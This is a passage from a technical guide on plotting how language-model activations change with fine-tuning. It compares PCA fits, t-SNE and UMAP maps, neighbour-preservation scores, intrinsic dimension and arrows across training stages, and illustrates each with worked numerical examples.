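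The plot can show how long the shift is compared with the spread among prompts, and whether all prompts moved similarly or a few moved a long way. The visible gap is not itself a finding, because the plot would have shown the full shift for any data. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* makes a related comparison between the change in each layer's features and the change in their leading principal component. In the running example, the features change by 3 and the leading component does not change.

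Random error can make this kind of plot look convincing even when the true shift is zero. If the paired differences for 100 prompts are independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the measured shift is about 6.4 units long. On an axis along that shift, every prompt appears to have moved in the same direction, by about 6.4 units give or take 1, because each prompt's own noise went into the average that set the axis.

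The researcher can remove the illusion by computing the direction from half of the prompts and plotting the other half. The held-out prompts move in that direction on average if the shift is real, and by 0 on average if the differences are noise. The illusion is weaker in real activations than in this example because their coordinates are correlated, but splitting the prompts takes little extra work. The split is also a good check on a joint fit in which the shift has become PC1.

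### Leaving out the centring step

Ning and colleagues ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to preserve the position of the origin. This suits their study of the geometry of vectors within single models, because the origin is a natural reference point if features are directions. But when comparing activations before and after training, not subtracting the mean can change the axes drastically.

Without centring, PCA works with C + mmᵀ instead of C. The extra term grows with the square of the mean, so if the data lie far from the origin, PC1 points roughly from the origin to the centre of the data. If we add 20 to the second coordinate of each of the eight vectors in the example, the difference between the models doesn't change, and a centred joint fit still shows the whole shift of 3. In an uncentred joint fit, PC1 points almost exactly along the second coordinate and PC2 along the first.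 The visible shift drops to about 0.23, although the two axes account for 99.5% of the total sum of squares. Software may report that figure as explained variance, but most of it comes from the data's distance from zero.

Very large activations make this worse because they are nearly constant. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B contributes its variance, almost 20,000, to a centred fit and more than 6.5 million to an uncentred one.

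An uncentred fit makes sense when distance from the origin matters, for instance if training may have lengthened every vector. A less drastic option is to centre as usual and project the zero vector onto the plot as an extra point to mark the origin.

### What the caption must contain

Each way of setting the axes answers a different question about the same vectors.

| Axes | Shift shown in the example | Question the plot answers |
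|---|---|---|
| Base fit | 0 | Did the vectors move along the directions in which the base model varies most? |
| Joint fit | 3 | Is the difference between the models among the largest sources of variation in the pooled data? |
| Separate fits, each centred | 0 | Do the two models arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern? |
| Shift direction plus one principal component | 3, by construction | How large is the shift compared with the spread among inputs, and do all inputs share it? |

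The base and joint fits are the natural pair for checking whether activations moved. A shift that appears only in the joint fit lies mostly outside the base model's main directions of variation. If a shift appears in neither, the only way to tell whether it is small or lies mostly outside both planes is to measure its length in the full activation space.

The caption has to name the vectors used to compute the axes, the mean that was subtracted and any rescaling, because a reader can't work these out from the points. When a panel combines several layers, the caption also needs to specify whether they share axes and how the signs were set. The explained variance should come with the name of the model or pool it refers to. The most useful addition is the length of the shift vector in the full space, next to its length in the plot. For the base fit of the example, a sufficient caption would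 be: "PC1 and PC2 of the base model's four vectors, centred on the base mean; tuned vectors projected onto the same axes. Explained variance: 100% (base). Shift: 3.0 in the full space, 0.0 in this plane."

An earlier study of image models left out these details. In 2024, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate people and used its judgements of how similar photographs are to build a dataset called AligNet. They then fine-tuned several image models on AligNet, including the classifier ViT-B, whose categories separate in the before-and-after panels. The caption describes the panels as a "2D latent space projection" without naming PCA or any other method, or identifying the vectors that set the axes. The panels could come from one shared fit or two separate ones, so readers can compare the grouping within each panel but can't measure how far a category moved between them.

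The grouping is the right thing to look at here because the fine-tuning objective compares dot products between pairs of image vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. The training therefore rewards how the images are arranged relative to one another, although a separate penalty also keeps the weights near their starting values.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured the rearrangement without using the projection, and the results support the picture in the two panels regardless of how the axes were chosen. Images from the same basic category tended to move closer together, those that shared only a broader category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and afterwards it placed them nearer to other animals.

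## Maps that keep neighbours together: t-SNE and UMAP

A PCA plot shows only two directions of the full space. If prompts fall into ten groups whose centres are all equally far apart, those centres span nine dimensions, and two axes capture only 2/9, or 22%, of the variance between them. Groups that are well separated in the full space can then overlap on the plot. t-SNE and UMAP avoid this problem by not using fixed axes. They place each point close to its nearest neighbours in the full space, but distort larger distances to do so.

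### How t-SNE places the points

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances into weights. For each vector xᵢ, the algorithm centres a Gaussian curve of width σᵢ on that vector and gives every other vector xⱼ the weight

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all vectors except xᵢ. Near neighbours get most of the weight, and distant vectors get almost none.

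The researcher controls the widths through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours given substantial weight and is typically between 5 and 50. If 30 neighbours share the weight equally, the perplexity is exactly 30. The algorithm searches for the width that gives each vector the chosen perplexity, so the curve is narrow where vectors are dense and wide where they are sparse. For n vectors, each pair's final weight is pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/(2n), so even an isolated vector has some influence on the map.

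Pairs of points in the plane also get weights, but from a different curve. The weight qᵢⱼ of two points at distance d is 1/(1 + d²) divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs. This curve falls much more slowly than a Gaussian, to compensate for the lack of room in a plane. In a ten-dimensional ball filled evenly with points, only 0.1% of them lie within half the radius of the centre, compared with 25% in a flat disc. A map that reproduces the short distances therefore can't fit all the moderately distant points at their proper distances, and the slower curve lets them sit further out. For a weight 100 times smaller than the maximum, two points are 2.1 units apart under the Gaussian used in an earlier version of the method and about 10 units apart under the t-SNE curve. Wide gaps between groups are thus partly a product of the method.

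The algorithm then moves the points to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of weights,

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

This loss penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.01 but the map separates them so that q = 0.0001, the pair adds 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046 to the loss. If the map instead places a distant pair close together, so that p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the pair's own term is only −0.0005. This error still raises the total loss slightly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

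Van der Maaten and Hinton's version starts with the points in a tiny random cloud and adjusts their positions over 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, it multiplies every pᵢⱼ by 4, which pulls groups into tight clumps and leaves empty space for them to move past one another. The random seed sets the starting cloud, so different seeds can lead to different final maps.

### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, build a network of neighbours first and then lay it out in the plane. The researcher chooses a number of neighbours, k, and the algorithm links each vector to its k nearest. If ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

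exp(−(d − ρ)/σ),

with σ set so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With 15 neighbours the total is 3.9. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, and vectors outside the list get 0.

The weight between two vectors may differ in each direction. UMAP combines the two weights as if they were independent probabilities that a link exists, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. In the plane, a pair of points at distance d gets the weight v = 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ). The constants a and b come from the minimum distance, a setting for how tightly points may pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as essentially aesthetic.

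If w is a pair's combined weight in the full space, the loss is

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))].

The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the second part for every pair would be slow, so the algorithm repels each point from a random sample of others. This sampling makes each run slightly different, even though UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout computed from the network of links rather than from random positions.

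The number of neighbours in UMAP works much like perplexity in t-SNE. Small values show fine detail but can break the map into many pieces, while large values show more of the broad arrangement and blur the detail.

### Why two separate maps cannot be compared

Comparing separate maps of the base and tuned models' activations cannot reliably show how the activations moved, even without randomness. Both algorithms use only the distances between vectors within the set they are given. If training adds the same vector to every activation or rotates them all together, those distances stay the same, so the map does not show the change.

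Even a uniform change in scale doesn't show up in these maps. If training doubled every distance between prompts, t-SNE would double its Gaussian widths to keep the same perplexity, and UMAP would double ρ and σ. The weights between prompts would stay the same, so each method would produce identical maps before and after training, given the same starting positions and random choices.

Two maps of the same data can differ. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. With a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a circle and three broke the loop in different places. With a perplexity of 50, all five runs produced the same map, apart from rotations and reflections.

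Procrustes alignment removes rotations and differences in size between two maps by moving, turning and rescaling one map to bring its points as close as possible to the matching points in the other. To measure how much distance would remain without any training, a researcher can map the base model twice with different seeds and align those two maps. A difference between the base and tuned maps is evidence of a change in arrangement only if it clearly exceeds that amount, and even then it gives no information about the shift.

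Starting both maps from the same positions also removes some arbitrary differences. For example, the tuned map can start from the finished base map. But after the first step, nothing keeps a prompt's two positions close together. And if all the tuned vectors have shifted equally, that shift does not move the points.

### One joint map, and why it splits into islands

An alternative is to put both models' vectors into one map, as in a joint PCA fit. The layout then takes into account the distances between the two models' vectors, but a small change can look dramatic.

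Suppose each tuned vector equals its twin, the base model's vector for the same prompt, plus an offset of length s perpendicular to all the variation among prompts. Suppose also that each vector has many neighbours from the same model at distance 10. By Pythagoras, those neighbours' twins in the other model are √(100 + s²) away from the vector, which is 31.6 for s = 30 and 60.8 for s = 60. The weights before normalisation depend on the width of the Gaussian.

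| Gaussian width | Same-model neighbour | Other-model neighbour, s = 30 | Other-model neighbour, s = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.00000001 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

At a width of 10, nearly all the weight stays within each model for both offsets, so t-SNE draws two islands. The pull between the islands is slight at s = 30 and far weaker at s = 60. The repulsion between two distant points falls roughly with the cube of their distance, so the islands' drift soon becomes very slow. The final gap therefore depends heavily on where the islands started and when the run stopped, and a reader can't use it to tell which offset was twice the other.

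At a width of 30, which corresponds to a higher perplexity, the models are still linked for s = 30, and their points would probably overlap. Plots of the same activations can therefore show two separate models or one shared cloud, depending on the perplexity.

Once the offset s is large enough, increasing it further may not change UMAP's network of links. If every vector has at least k same-model neighbours at distance 10, no neighbour list includes a vector from the other model once s exceeds 10. The network is then the same for offsets of 11, 30 and 3,000. It consists of two unconnected copies, and the gap between them in the plot comes from the starting layout and the random repulsion.

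Two models can also form separate islands when they differ much less than the prompts do. If unrelated prompts are typically 100 apart, the total variance among prompts is about 5,000. An offset of 30 between the models adds 30²/4 = 225 in a joint fit, or about 4% of the pooled variance. Islands can still appear because the map depends on how the offset compares with the distance to the *nearest* neighbours, which may be the most similar prompts in the set.

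Subtracting each model's mean before making the joint map is a useful check. In this example, every tuned point then lands exactly on its twin. If the islands remain after the subtraction in real data, the models differ by more than a uniform shift. The length of the shift has to be measured in the full activation space.

### Fitted, aligned and parametric maps

Another way to compare the models is to fit a map to the base vectors and use it to place the tuned ones. Working within single models, Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 vectors and used it to place 500,000 others. They drew those 500,000 at random from the same recordings, so the placed vectors probably resembled the ones used to fit the map, whereas tuned vectors may not resemble base vectors as closely.

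In the islands example, the nearest base vector to each tuned vector is always its twin. A map that places new points according to their base neighbours therefore puts each tuned point close to its twin, whether the offset is 30 or 3,000. From the same data, the joint map shows two separate islands and the fitted map shows almost no movement.

An aligned map lays out both models' activations together, with a penalty for placing a prompt's two points far apart, such as λ times the squared distance between them. This makes individual prompts easier to follow, but the researcher's choice of λ controls how much they appear to move. When λ is zero, the two models' maps are unrelated, and when it is very large, each prompt's two points coincide. A movement that appears over a wide range of λ is more credible than one that appears at a single setting.

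Parametric maps use a neural network to turn any activation vector into a position in the plane, so the same fixed function can place activations from both models. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes such a version of UMAP, along with a progressive version for data that arrive later. A fixed function avoids arbitrary rotations between runs, but it can be unreliable for vectors unlike its training data. Suppose the network is trained only on base vectors, and the offset lies along a coordinate that is zero in all of them. Training then never corrects the network's initial weights for that coordinate, because they are always multiplied by zero, so the tuned points could land anywhere. Training on both models' vectors avoids this but brings back the islands.

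### Misleading sizes, gaps and clumps

Much of the evidence on how these maps can be misread comes from artificial data, where the right answer is known. Wattenberg and colleagues made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size because it adapts its Gaussian width to local density. The size of a cluster in a t-SNE map therefore can't show that fine-tuning made a group of prompts "tighter".

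Gaps between clusters are only slightly more informative. Wattenberg and colleagues tested t-SNE on three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well. A perplexity that worked in a pilot with a few prompts may therefore fail on the full set.

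Both methods can also show clusters in data that has none. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 showed striking clumps. McInnes and colleagues found similar false structure when they ran UMAP with few neighbours on points spread evenly through a cube. They advise particular care with fewer than 500 vectors, where UMAP's approximations can also harm the result.

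Colouring the points by prompt topic helps readers tell real groupings from noise. The algorithms in these papers don't use the topic labels when placing points, so clumps that arise from noise would match the topics only by chance. This check doesn't work if a researcher names the clumps after looking at them.

It is less clear whether UMAP preserves the broad arrangement better than t-SNE does. McInnes and colleagues argue that it does, citing maps of handwritten digits and clothing in which similar categories lie near one another. They also tested stability on a dataset of one million cells by mapping random subsets and aligning each with the map of the full data. With 5% of the cells, UMAP's error per point was already lower than t-SNE's lowest.

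That is good evidence that UMAP as people normally run it is more stable, at least on data with only 17 measurements per cell. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm itself, because UMAP starts from a spectral layout of the data, which McInnes and colleagues credit with greater stability, while the original t-SNE starts at random. A fairer test would give both methods the same start. McInnes and colleagues also suggest that UMAP may be the wrong choice when the broad arrangement is the main interest. Ning and colleagues chose UMAP over t-SNE because they expected it to keep global relationships better, but switched to PCA to study the curves that token positions trace, since UMAP doesn't reliably preserve geometric shapes.

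### A case where PCA and UMAP disagree

In *Focus on What Matters*, Abbes, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) applied t-SNE and UMAP to the same network before and after a second stage of training. The network is an image model that compresses a fetal ultrasound scan to 128 numbers and reconstructs the scan from them. The first stage trained it to reproduce whole images, and the second refined its reconstruction of the small region at the back of the neck that doctors measure. The scans came from three hospitals, and training for this comparison excluded the third hospital's scans.

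In the PCA plots, scans from the three hospitals overlap heavily both before and after the second stage. In the UMAP plots, scans from the third hospital are partly separate from the rest. A reader who saw only the PCA plots might miss this difference and conclude that the network represents all the hospitals alike.

Measurements in all 128 dimensions support UMAP on this point. Abbes and colleagues scored each scan's distance from the training data, allowing for how much the data vary in each direction. This score separated the third hospital's scans from the others with an accuracy measure of 0.9953 before the second stage and 0.9956 after it. On that measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scans did differ between hospitals, and PCA's two axes missed most of that difference.

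Neither method shows much change after the second stage of training, and Abbes and colleagues conclude that the refinement preserved the overall structure. The hospital scores are consistent with that conclusion, but the UMAP panels add little support because it is unclear from the captions whether the two stages share a map. Separate maps would look alike even if training had shifted every vector equally or doubled every distance.

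### When a neighbour map is the better choice

These maps are most useful for questions about groups, especially when there are more groups than two axes can separate. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits and separated the ten classes almost completely. They also tested a version of t-SNE that used all 60,000 images to compute the weights, and its map kept the neighbours that matter for predicting a digit's class. Predicting the class from the nearest neighbour gave an error of 5.13% in the two-dimensional map, compared with 5.75% using the original 784 pixel values.

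A map of one language model's activations can show that a set of "harmful" prompts contains several distinct kinds of request, or that a few prompts are near-duplicates. A researcher can then measure the shift for each kind separately, because an average over the whole set might hide shifts in opposite directions. Ning and colleagues used UMAP to look for groups in a similar way, and found that the outputs of attention and MLP components occupy different regions. PCA showed the same separation, so the finding doesn't depend on UMAP's distortions.

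How researchers prepare the vectors still matters. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 dimensions with PCA, which saves time and removes some noise. Computing such components from the base model alone can hide a shift, just as a base fit can. Cosine distance, which Ning and colleagues used with UMAP, ignores vector length, so it has the same advantages and drawbacks as scaling every vector to unit length.

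A usable map needs several hundred vectors, and it should be redrawn with at least three settings of perplexity or number of neighbours and with several seeds. The caption should give those settings, the distance measure, and whether the models share a map. Groups that appear in most versions are worth testing in the full space, ideally on prompts not used to find them. PCA is better for measuring the distance or direction of a movement, because its axes are fixed directions and a length along them means the same thing everywhere on the plot.

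## What is lost when thousands of dimensions become two

Different methods of making a two-dimensional plot lose different information. PCA can put two distant vectors on the same spot, while t-SNE and UMAP can also separate close neighbours. With any method, an arrow between centroids doesn't show changes in how the points spread around them. Axes chosen for high variance tend to miss movement in directions where the activations vary little. A researcher who has kept the full vectors can measure each of these losses.

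### Explained variance as distance kept

Explained variance has a simple geometric meaning. Draw two vectors at random from the data and average the squared distance between them over all possible draws. In each coordinate, the average squared difference is twice the variance, so the total is

2(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. The plot keeps only the first two terms. The average squared distance between plotted points, divided by the average in the full space, is therefore exactly the explained variance. If a plot explains 25% of the variance, it keeps 25% of the mean squared distance, and distances typically shrink to about half.

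Individual pairs of points can differ greatly from this average. A PCA projection never lengthens a distance, so two points far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the full space, but points that overlap on the plot may be identical or far apart in the full space.

Published figures for the share of variance explained by the top principal components cover almost the whole possible range. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that PC1 explains 44–71% of the variance at key positions in the model and PC2 another 16–30%, but still warns that the curved shapes in its plots could be distortions, because the full space has 2,560 dimensions. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in stages, each covering a different set of people under invented names. In a PCA of the tuned model's activations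 for people from two stages, the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found both extremes within one small model, Pythia-160M.

| Source | Vectors | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M, embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% |
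| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M, after final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Layer 24, one token position | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, layer 13 of 16, last token | under 7% | under 6% |

A plot can capture a high share of the variance without being informative. In three untrained copies of Pythia-160M, PC1 never explained more than about 5% of the variance at any layer, so the dominant direction at layer 4 is a product of training. If massive activations are responsible, as the paper's title suggests, most of the distance in a layer-4 plot separates a few unusual tokens from all the others. Prompts that differ in only one or two respects also tend to give a higher share than a varied set, even in the same model.

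### How much of the shift the plot captures

Explained variance does not reliably measure the shift between two models. In the base fit of the three-number example, it was 100%, but the plot showed no shift.

In a joint fit, explained variance gives only an upper limit on how much of the shift is missing from the plot. With equal numbers of samples from before and after training, the shift adds a quarter of its squared length to the pooled variance. If the total variance is 100 and the plot explains 90% of it, the directions outside the plot have a combined variance of 10. The hidden part of the shift can therefore have a squared length of up to 40, or a length of about 6.3. The typical distance between two vectors in this pool is about 14, so the plot could leave out a substantial movement.

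The captured share of the shift measures the loss directly. It is the squared length of the projected shift vector divided by its squared length in the full space:

((u₁·d)² + (u₂·d)²) / |d|²,

where d is the shift vector and u₁ and u₂ are the unit-length directions of the two axes. A share of 1% means that the plotted arrow has 10% of the shift's true length.

Two reference values help in judging this number. The first is the average share for a random direction. In n dimensions, the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n, so two of them average 2/n. For n = 4,096, this is 0.05% of the squared length, or about 2% of the length. Only about one random direction in 20 has a share above 0.15%.

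The other reference value is the share of variance that the base fit explains. If the shift resembled the difference between two randomly chosen prompts in the base model, the plotted plane would on average capture that same share of it. Suppose the base fit explains 40% of the variance and the plane captures 1% of the shift. That 1% is about 20 times the share expected for a random direction, but one-fortieth of the share expected for a difference between two prompts.

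A two-dimensional plot can reverse a comparison between models when it captures a different share of each model's shift. Suppose one tuned model has moved 10 units and the plot captures 36% of its squared shift, while a second has moved 30 units and the plot captures 1%. The plotted arrows are 6 and 3 units long, so the second model appears to have moved half as far as the first, although it actually moved three times as far.

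Small samples make the captured share look too low, because random error lengthens the measured shift mostly outside the plane. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the error adds about 41 to the squared length. A true shift of 5 units that lies entirely in the plane would then show a captured share of 38% instead of 100%. Subtracting the expected error from both the squared length in the plane and the total squared length corrects this on average.

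### False and missing neighbours

Distances along fixed axes mean little in a t-SNE or UMAP map, so researchers judge these maps by how well they preserve neighbours. In *Local multidimensional scaling*, Venna and Kaski call a map trustworthy if points that are close on it are also close in the original data, and continuous if points that are close in the original data stay close on the map. They argue that every non-linear projection has to compromise between trustworthiness and continuity.

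Both scores start from each point's k nearest neighbours. A false neighbour of point i is among its k nearest on the plot but not in the full space. In the form given in *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method*, trustworthiness for n points is

1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (rᵢⱼ − k),

where the sum runs over every point i and each of its false neighbours j, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank by distance from i in the full space. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, which are among the k nearest in the full space but not on the plot, and takes their ranks on the plot.

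Four prompts are enough to show the calculation. On axes fitted to the base model, the tuned model's vectors for prompts A, B, C and D lie at 0, 2, 0.5 and 3 along PC1 and at the same height on PC2. Training has also moved C and D 10 units along a third direction, which the plot leaves out. In the full space, A and B are therefore nearest neighbours, as are C and D. With k = 1, the results are:

| Prompt | Nearest in full space | Nearest on plot | False neighbour's rank in full space | Missing neighbour's rank on plot |
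|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 2 | 2 |
| B | A | D | 2 | 3 |
| C | D | A | 2 | 3 |
| D | C | B | 2 | 2 |

The factor in front of the sum is 2/(4 × 1 × 4), or 1/8. Subtracting k = 1 from each rank and adding the results gives 4 for the false neighbours and 6 for the missing ones. Trustworthiness is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and continuity is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.

A score of 0.5 is poor on a realistic number of points. *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression* (Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues, 2003) estimated that neighbours chosen at random score about 0.5 on both measures, and treated a random linear projection as roughly the worst result a real method would produce. The score of the same vectors projected onto two random axes is therefore a useful baseline for an activation plot.

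PCA and neighbour maps tend to fail differently. PCA can make distant vectors look close because it drops directions, but vectors that are very close always stay close. According to *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024), neighbour maps can be discontinuous, so a tiny difference between two inputs can put them in distant parts of the map. This can separate connected clusters or break an even shape into pieces. In a joint map of two models, it could put a prompt's base and tuned vectors in separate clusters even if they are close in the full space.

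Neither score measures the shift. Both use only the ranks of distances, so scoring each model's map separately misses a uniform shift.

### Changes that leave the centroid in place

Activations can move even when the shift vector is zero. If training moves the activations for half the prompts 5 units in one direction and those for the other half 5 units in the opposite direction, the centroid doesn't move. The average length of the individual difference vectors is 5, while the length of the shift vector is 0. The two numbers would be equal if all the activations had moved in the same direction.

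The cloud can also widen, narrow or rotate while its centroid stays fixed. A researcher can detect a change in spread by comparing the total variance of each model's vectors, and a change in orientation by calculating what percentage of the tuned model's variance lies in the base model's PC1–PC2 plane. If the plane holds 40% of the base model's variance but only 15% of the tuned model's, the share outside the plane has risen from 60% to 85%.

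Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a difference of this kind between groups of inputs within one tuned model. They measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the last token, it averaged 0.52 among people from the first training stage and 0.41 among people from the second. The more recently learned group was more spread out, which comparing the two centroids would not show.

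### Why important features can have little variance

A large difference between groups can be hard to see on a PCA plot if it lies in a direction of low variance. In their main experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data about six sets of people in turn, then asked the same new question about everyone and recorded the last token's activation vector. They averaged the vectors for each set and ran PCA on the six averages. The plane of the first two components explained 82.4% of the variance among the averages, but only 1.13% of the variance among the individual vectors.

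In the two-stage version, the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of PC1 and PC2, but the information was still in the full vectors. A linear probe, a classifier that scores each vector with a weighted sum, distinguished people from the first and last of the six stages with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not seen. Probes performed at chance on a model without the fine-tuning, so the difference came from training.

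A direction can separate two groups well even if it accounts for a tiny share of the total variance. Suppose two groups of equal size are normally distributed along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 2.56 apart. A boundary halfway between the means classifies 90% of the points correctly. The variance along this direction is 1 + 2.56²/4, or about 2.6. If the total variance over all directions is 1,000, this direction accounts for only 0.26% of it.

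Low variance often means that a feature is rare. A feature that adds a units along its direction on a fraction p of prompts, and nothing on the rest, has a variance of a²p(1 − p). If it adds 10 units on half of all prompts, its variance is 25, but if it adds 10 units on only 1% of them, its variance is 0.99. Suppose the rare feature marks requests for dangerous information, and fine-tuning triples its strength. The vectors for those requests move 20 units, but the centroid of all prompts moves only 0.2. Plotting the rare prompts separately would show the change if the axes include the feature's direction.

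Features may also share dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Ning and colleagues describe, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. PCA's axes are exactly perpendicular, so they can't line up with all of these features. For example, if two uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1 and their directions are 60 degrees apart, PC1 lies halfway between them with a variance of 1.5, and PC2 has a variance of 0.5. Strengthening either feature moves the points the same way along PC1, so a reader can't tell from PC1 alone which feature training changed.

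*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives similar reasons for PCA's weaknesses: much of the interesting information depends on context, and features often overlap. In the benchmarks it cites, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, but it beat sparse autoencoders at some tasks that involve locating information in a model.

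A feature can also have low variance because it is hard to compute. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by two independent features, one easy and one hard. In the last layer before the output, which served both tasks in the same way, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

The hard feature still controlled the network's answers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) altered the activations of such networks and found that flipping the answer for the hard feature took smaller changes than for the easy one, because the hard feature occupied less variance. When they kept only the top principal components, the harder features degraded first. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, since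 a probe can find information that the model never uses. The main limitation is that the networks were small and the tasks artificial.

High variance doesn't guarantee that a direction matters. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) examined which principal components affected later computation. Across five random seeds, about 14 components in the middle layer appeared irrelevant, compared with 3 directions found by the paper's own method. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compared the directions of greatest variance in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with those found by canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions in two datasets that vary together. The two sets were 96% different. The paper treats the canonical correlation directions as the functionally important ones, but it tested only two models on one text collection, mostly with 16 samples.

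### How many dimensions the activations need

The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of independent ways in which they vary, allowing for curved shapes. Points along a winding line have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many coordinates they have. Intrinsic dimension gives a rough idea of how many dimensions a faithful map would need.

*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025) estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should fall below 2^(1/d). This median is 1.41 for d = 2 but only 1.035 for d = 20, because in many dimensions the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios.

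The measured intrinsic dimension of activations is far below the number of entries in each vector but well above two. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 entries. Studies of fine-tuning report values in the same range but differ in how much change they find. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension was only 0.57 higher than in the base models. In longer runs it sometimes fell at first but generally rose later, with larger changes in later layers.

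Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a larger increase. When Llama-3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, its intrinsic dimension peaked around layer 16, at 14 in the base model and 21 after fine-tuning. Adding five worked examples to the base model's prompt raised the peak only to 16.5, whereas Janapati and Ji found that examples raised the dimension more than fine-tuning did. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different estimators, and Janapati and Ji averaged over layers instead of comparing peaks.

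The change in intrinsic dimension also depends on the text used to measure it. *Less is More* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on text from Reddit. The intrinsic dimension changed markedly for Reddit text but hardly at all for two other collections. Even when the value stays the same, the activations may have moved, since shifting them all by the same amount does not affect it.

It may take many more than 20 principal components to describe a set of vectors with an intrinsic dimension of 20, because PCA's axes are straight and the data may curve. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of activations recorded during step-by-step reasoning, cumulative explained variance flattened only after about 128 components.

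For some purposes, a small fraction of the dimensions is enough. Yao and colleagues used the difference between group means to separate rhetorical from genuine questions, and keeping only 64 components of each vector changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. The 64th component explained well under 1% of the variance. But they were distinguishing between kinds of input, and a shift caused by training could still lie outside those 64 directions. Calculating the shift's captured share for 64 axes instead of two would show whether it does. For comparison, a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a share of about 1.6%.

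## Plotting movement across layers and training stages

Many plots cover dozens of layers, several training stages or a long series of checkpoints. They usually show movement with lines between paired points, arrows between centroids, one point per layer, or a path through checkpoints. Each of these methods can mislead even when the axes suit the question.

### Lines and arrows

A line from each prompt's base point to its tuned point shows whether the prompts moved together, scattered or split into groups. The plot becomes hard to read with more than a hundred or so lines, and the longest lines attract most of the attention. If 480 of 500 prompts move 1 unit and the other 20 move 30 units, those 20 make up 56% of the total line length, so the model appears to have changed a lot even though most prompts barely moved. Plotting only a random sample of the lines reduces the clutter.

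An arrow between centroids replaces all the lines with their average. If all 500 prompts in this example move in the same direction, the arrow is 2.16 units long, even though no single prompt moved that distance. Movements in opposite directions cancel out. A few dozen faint lines for individual prompts, drawn behind the arrow, are enough to show whether it is typical of their movements.

With more than one training stage, an arrow can start from the base model or from the previous stage, and its length depends on which. If SFT moves the centroid by (6, 0) and RL then moves it by (−4, 3), the arrow for the RL stage alone is 5 units long. The arrow from the base model to the final model, which shows the net change from both stages, is only 3.6 units long, so RL has brought the model closer to the base than it was after SFT. A caption that gives only "the shift after RL" could refer to either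 arrow.

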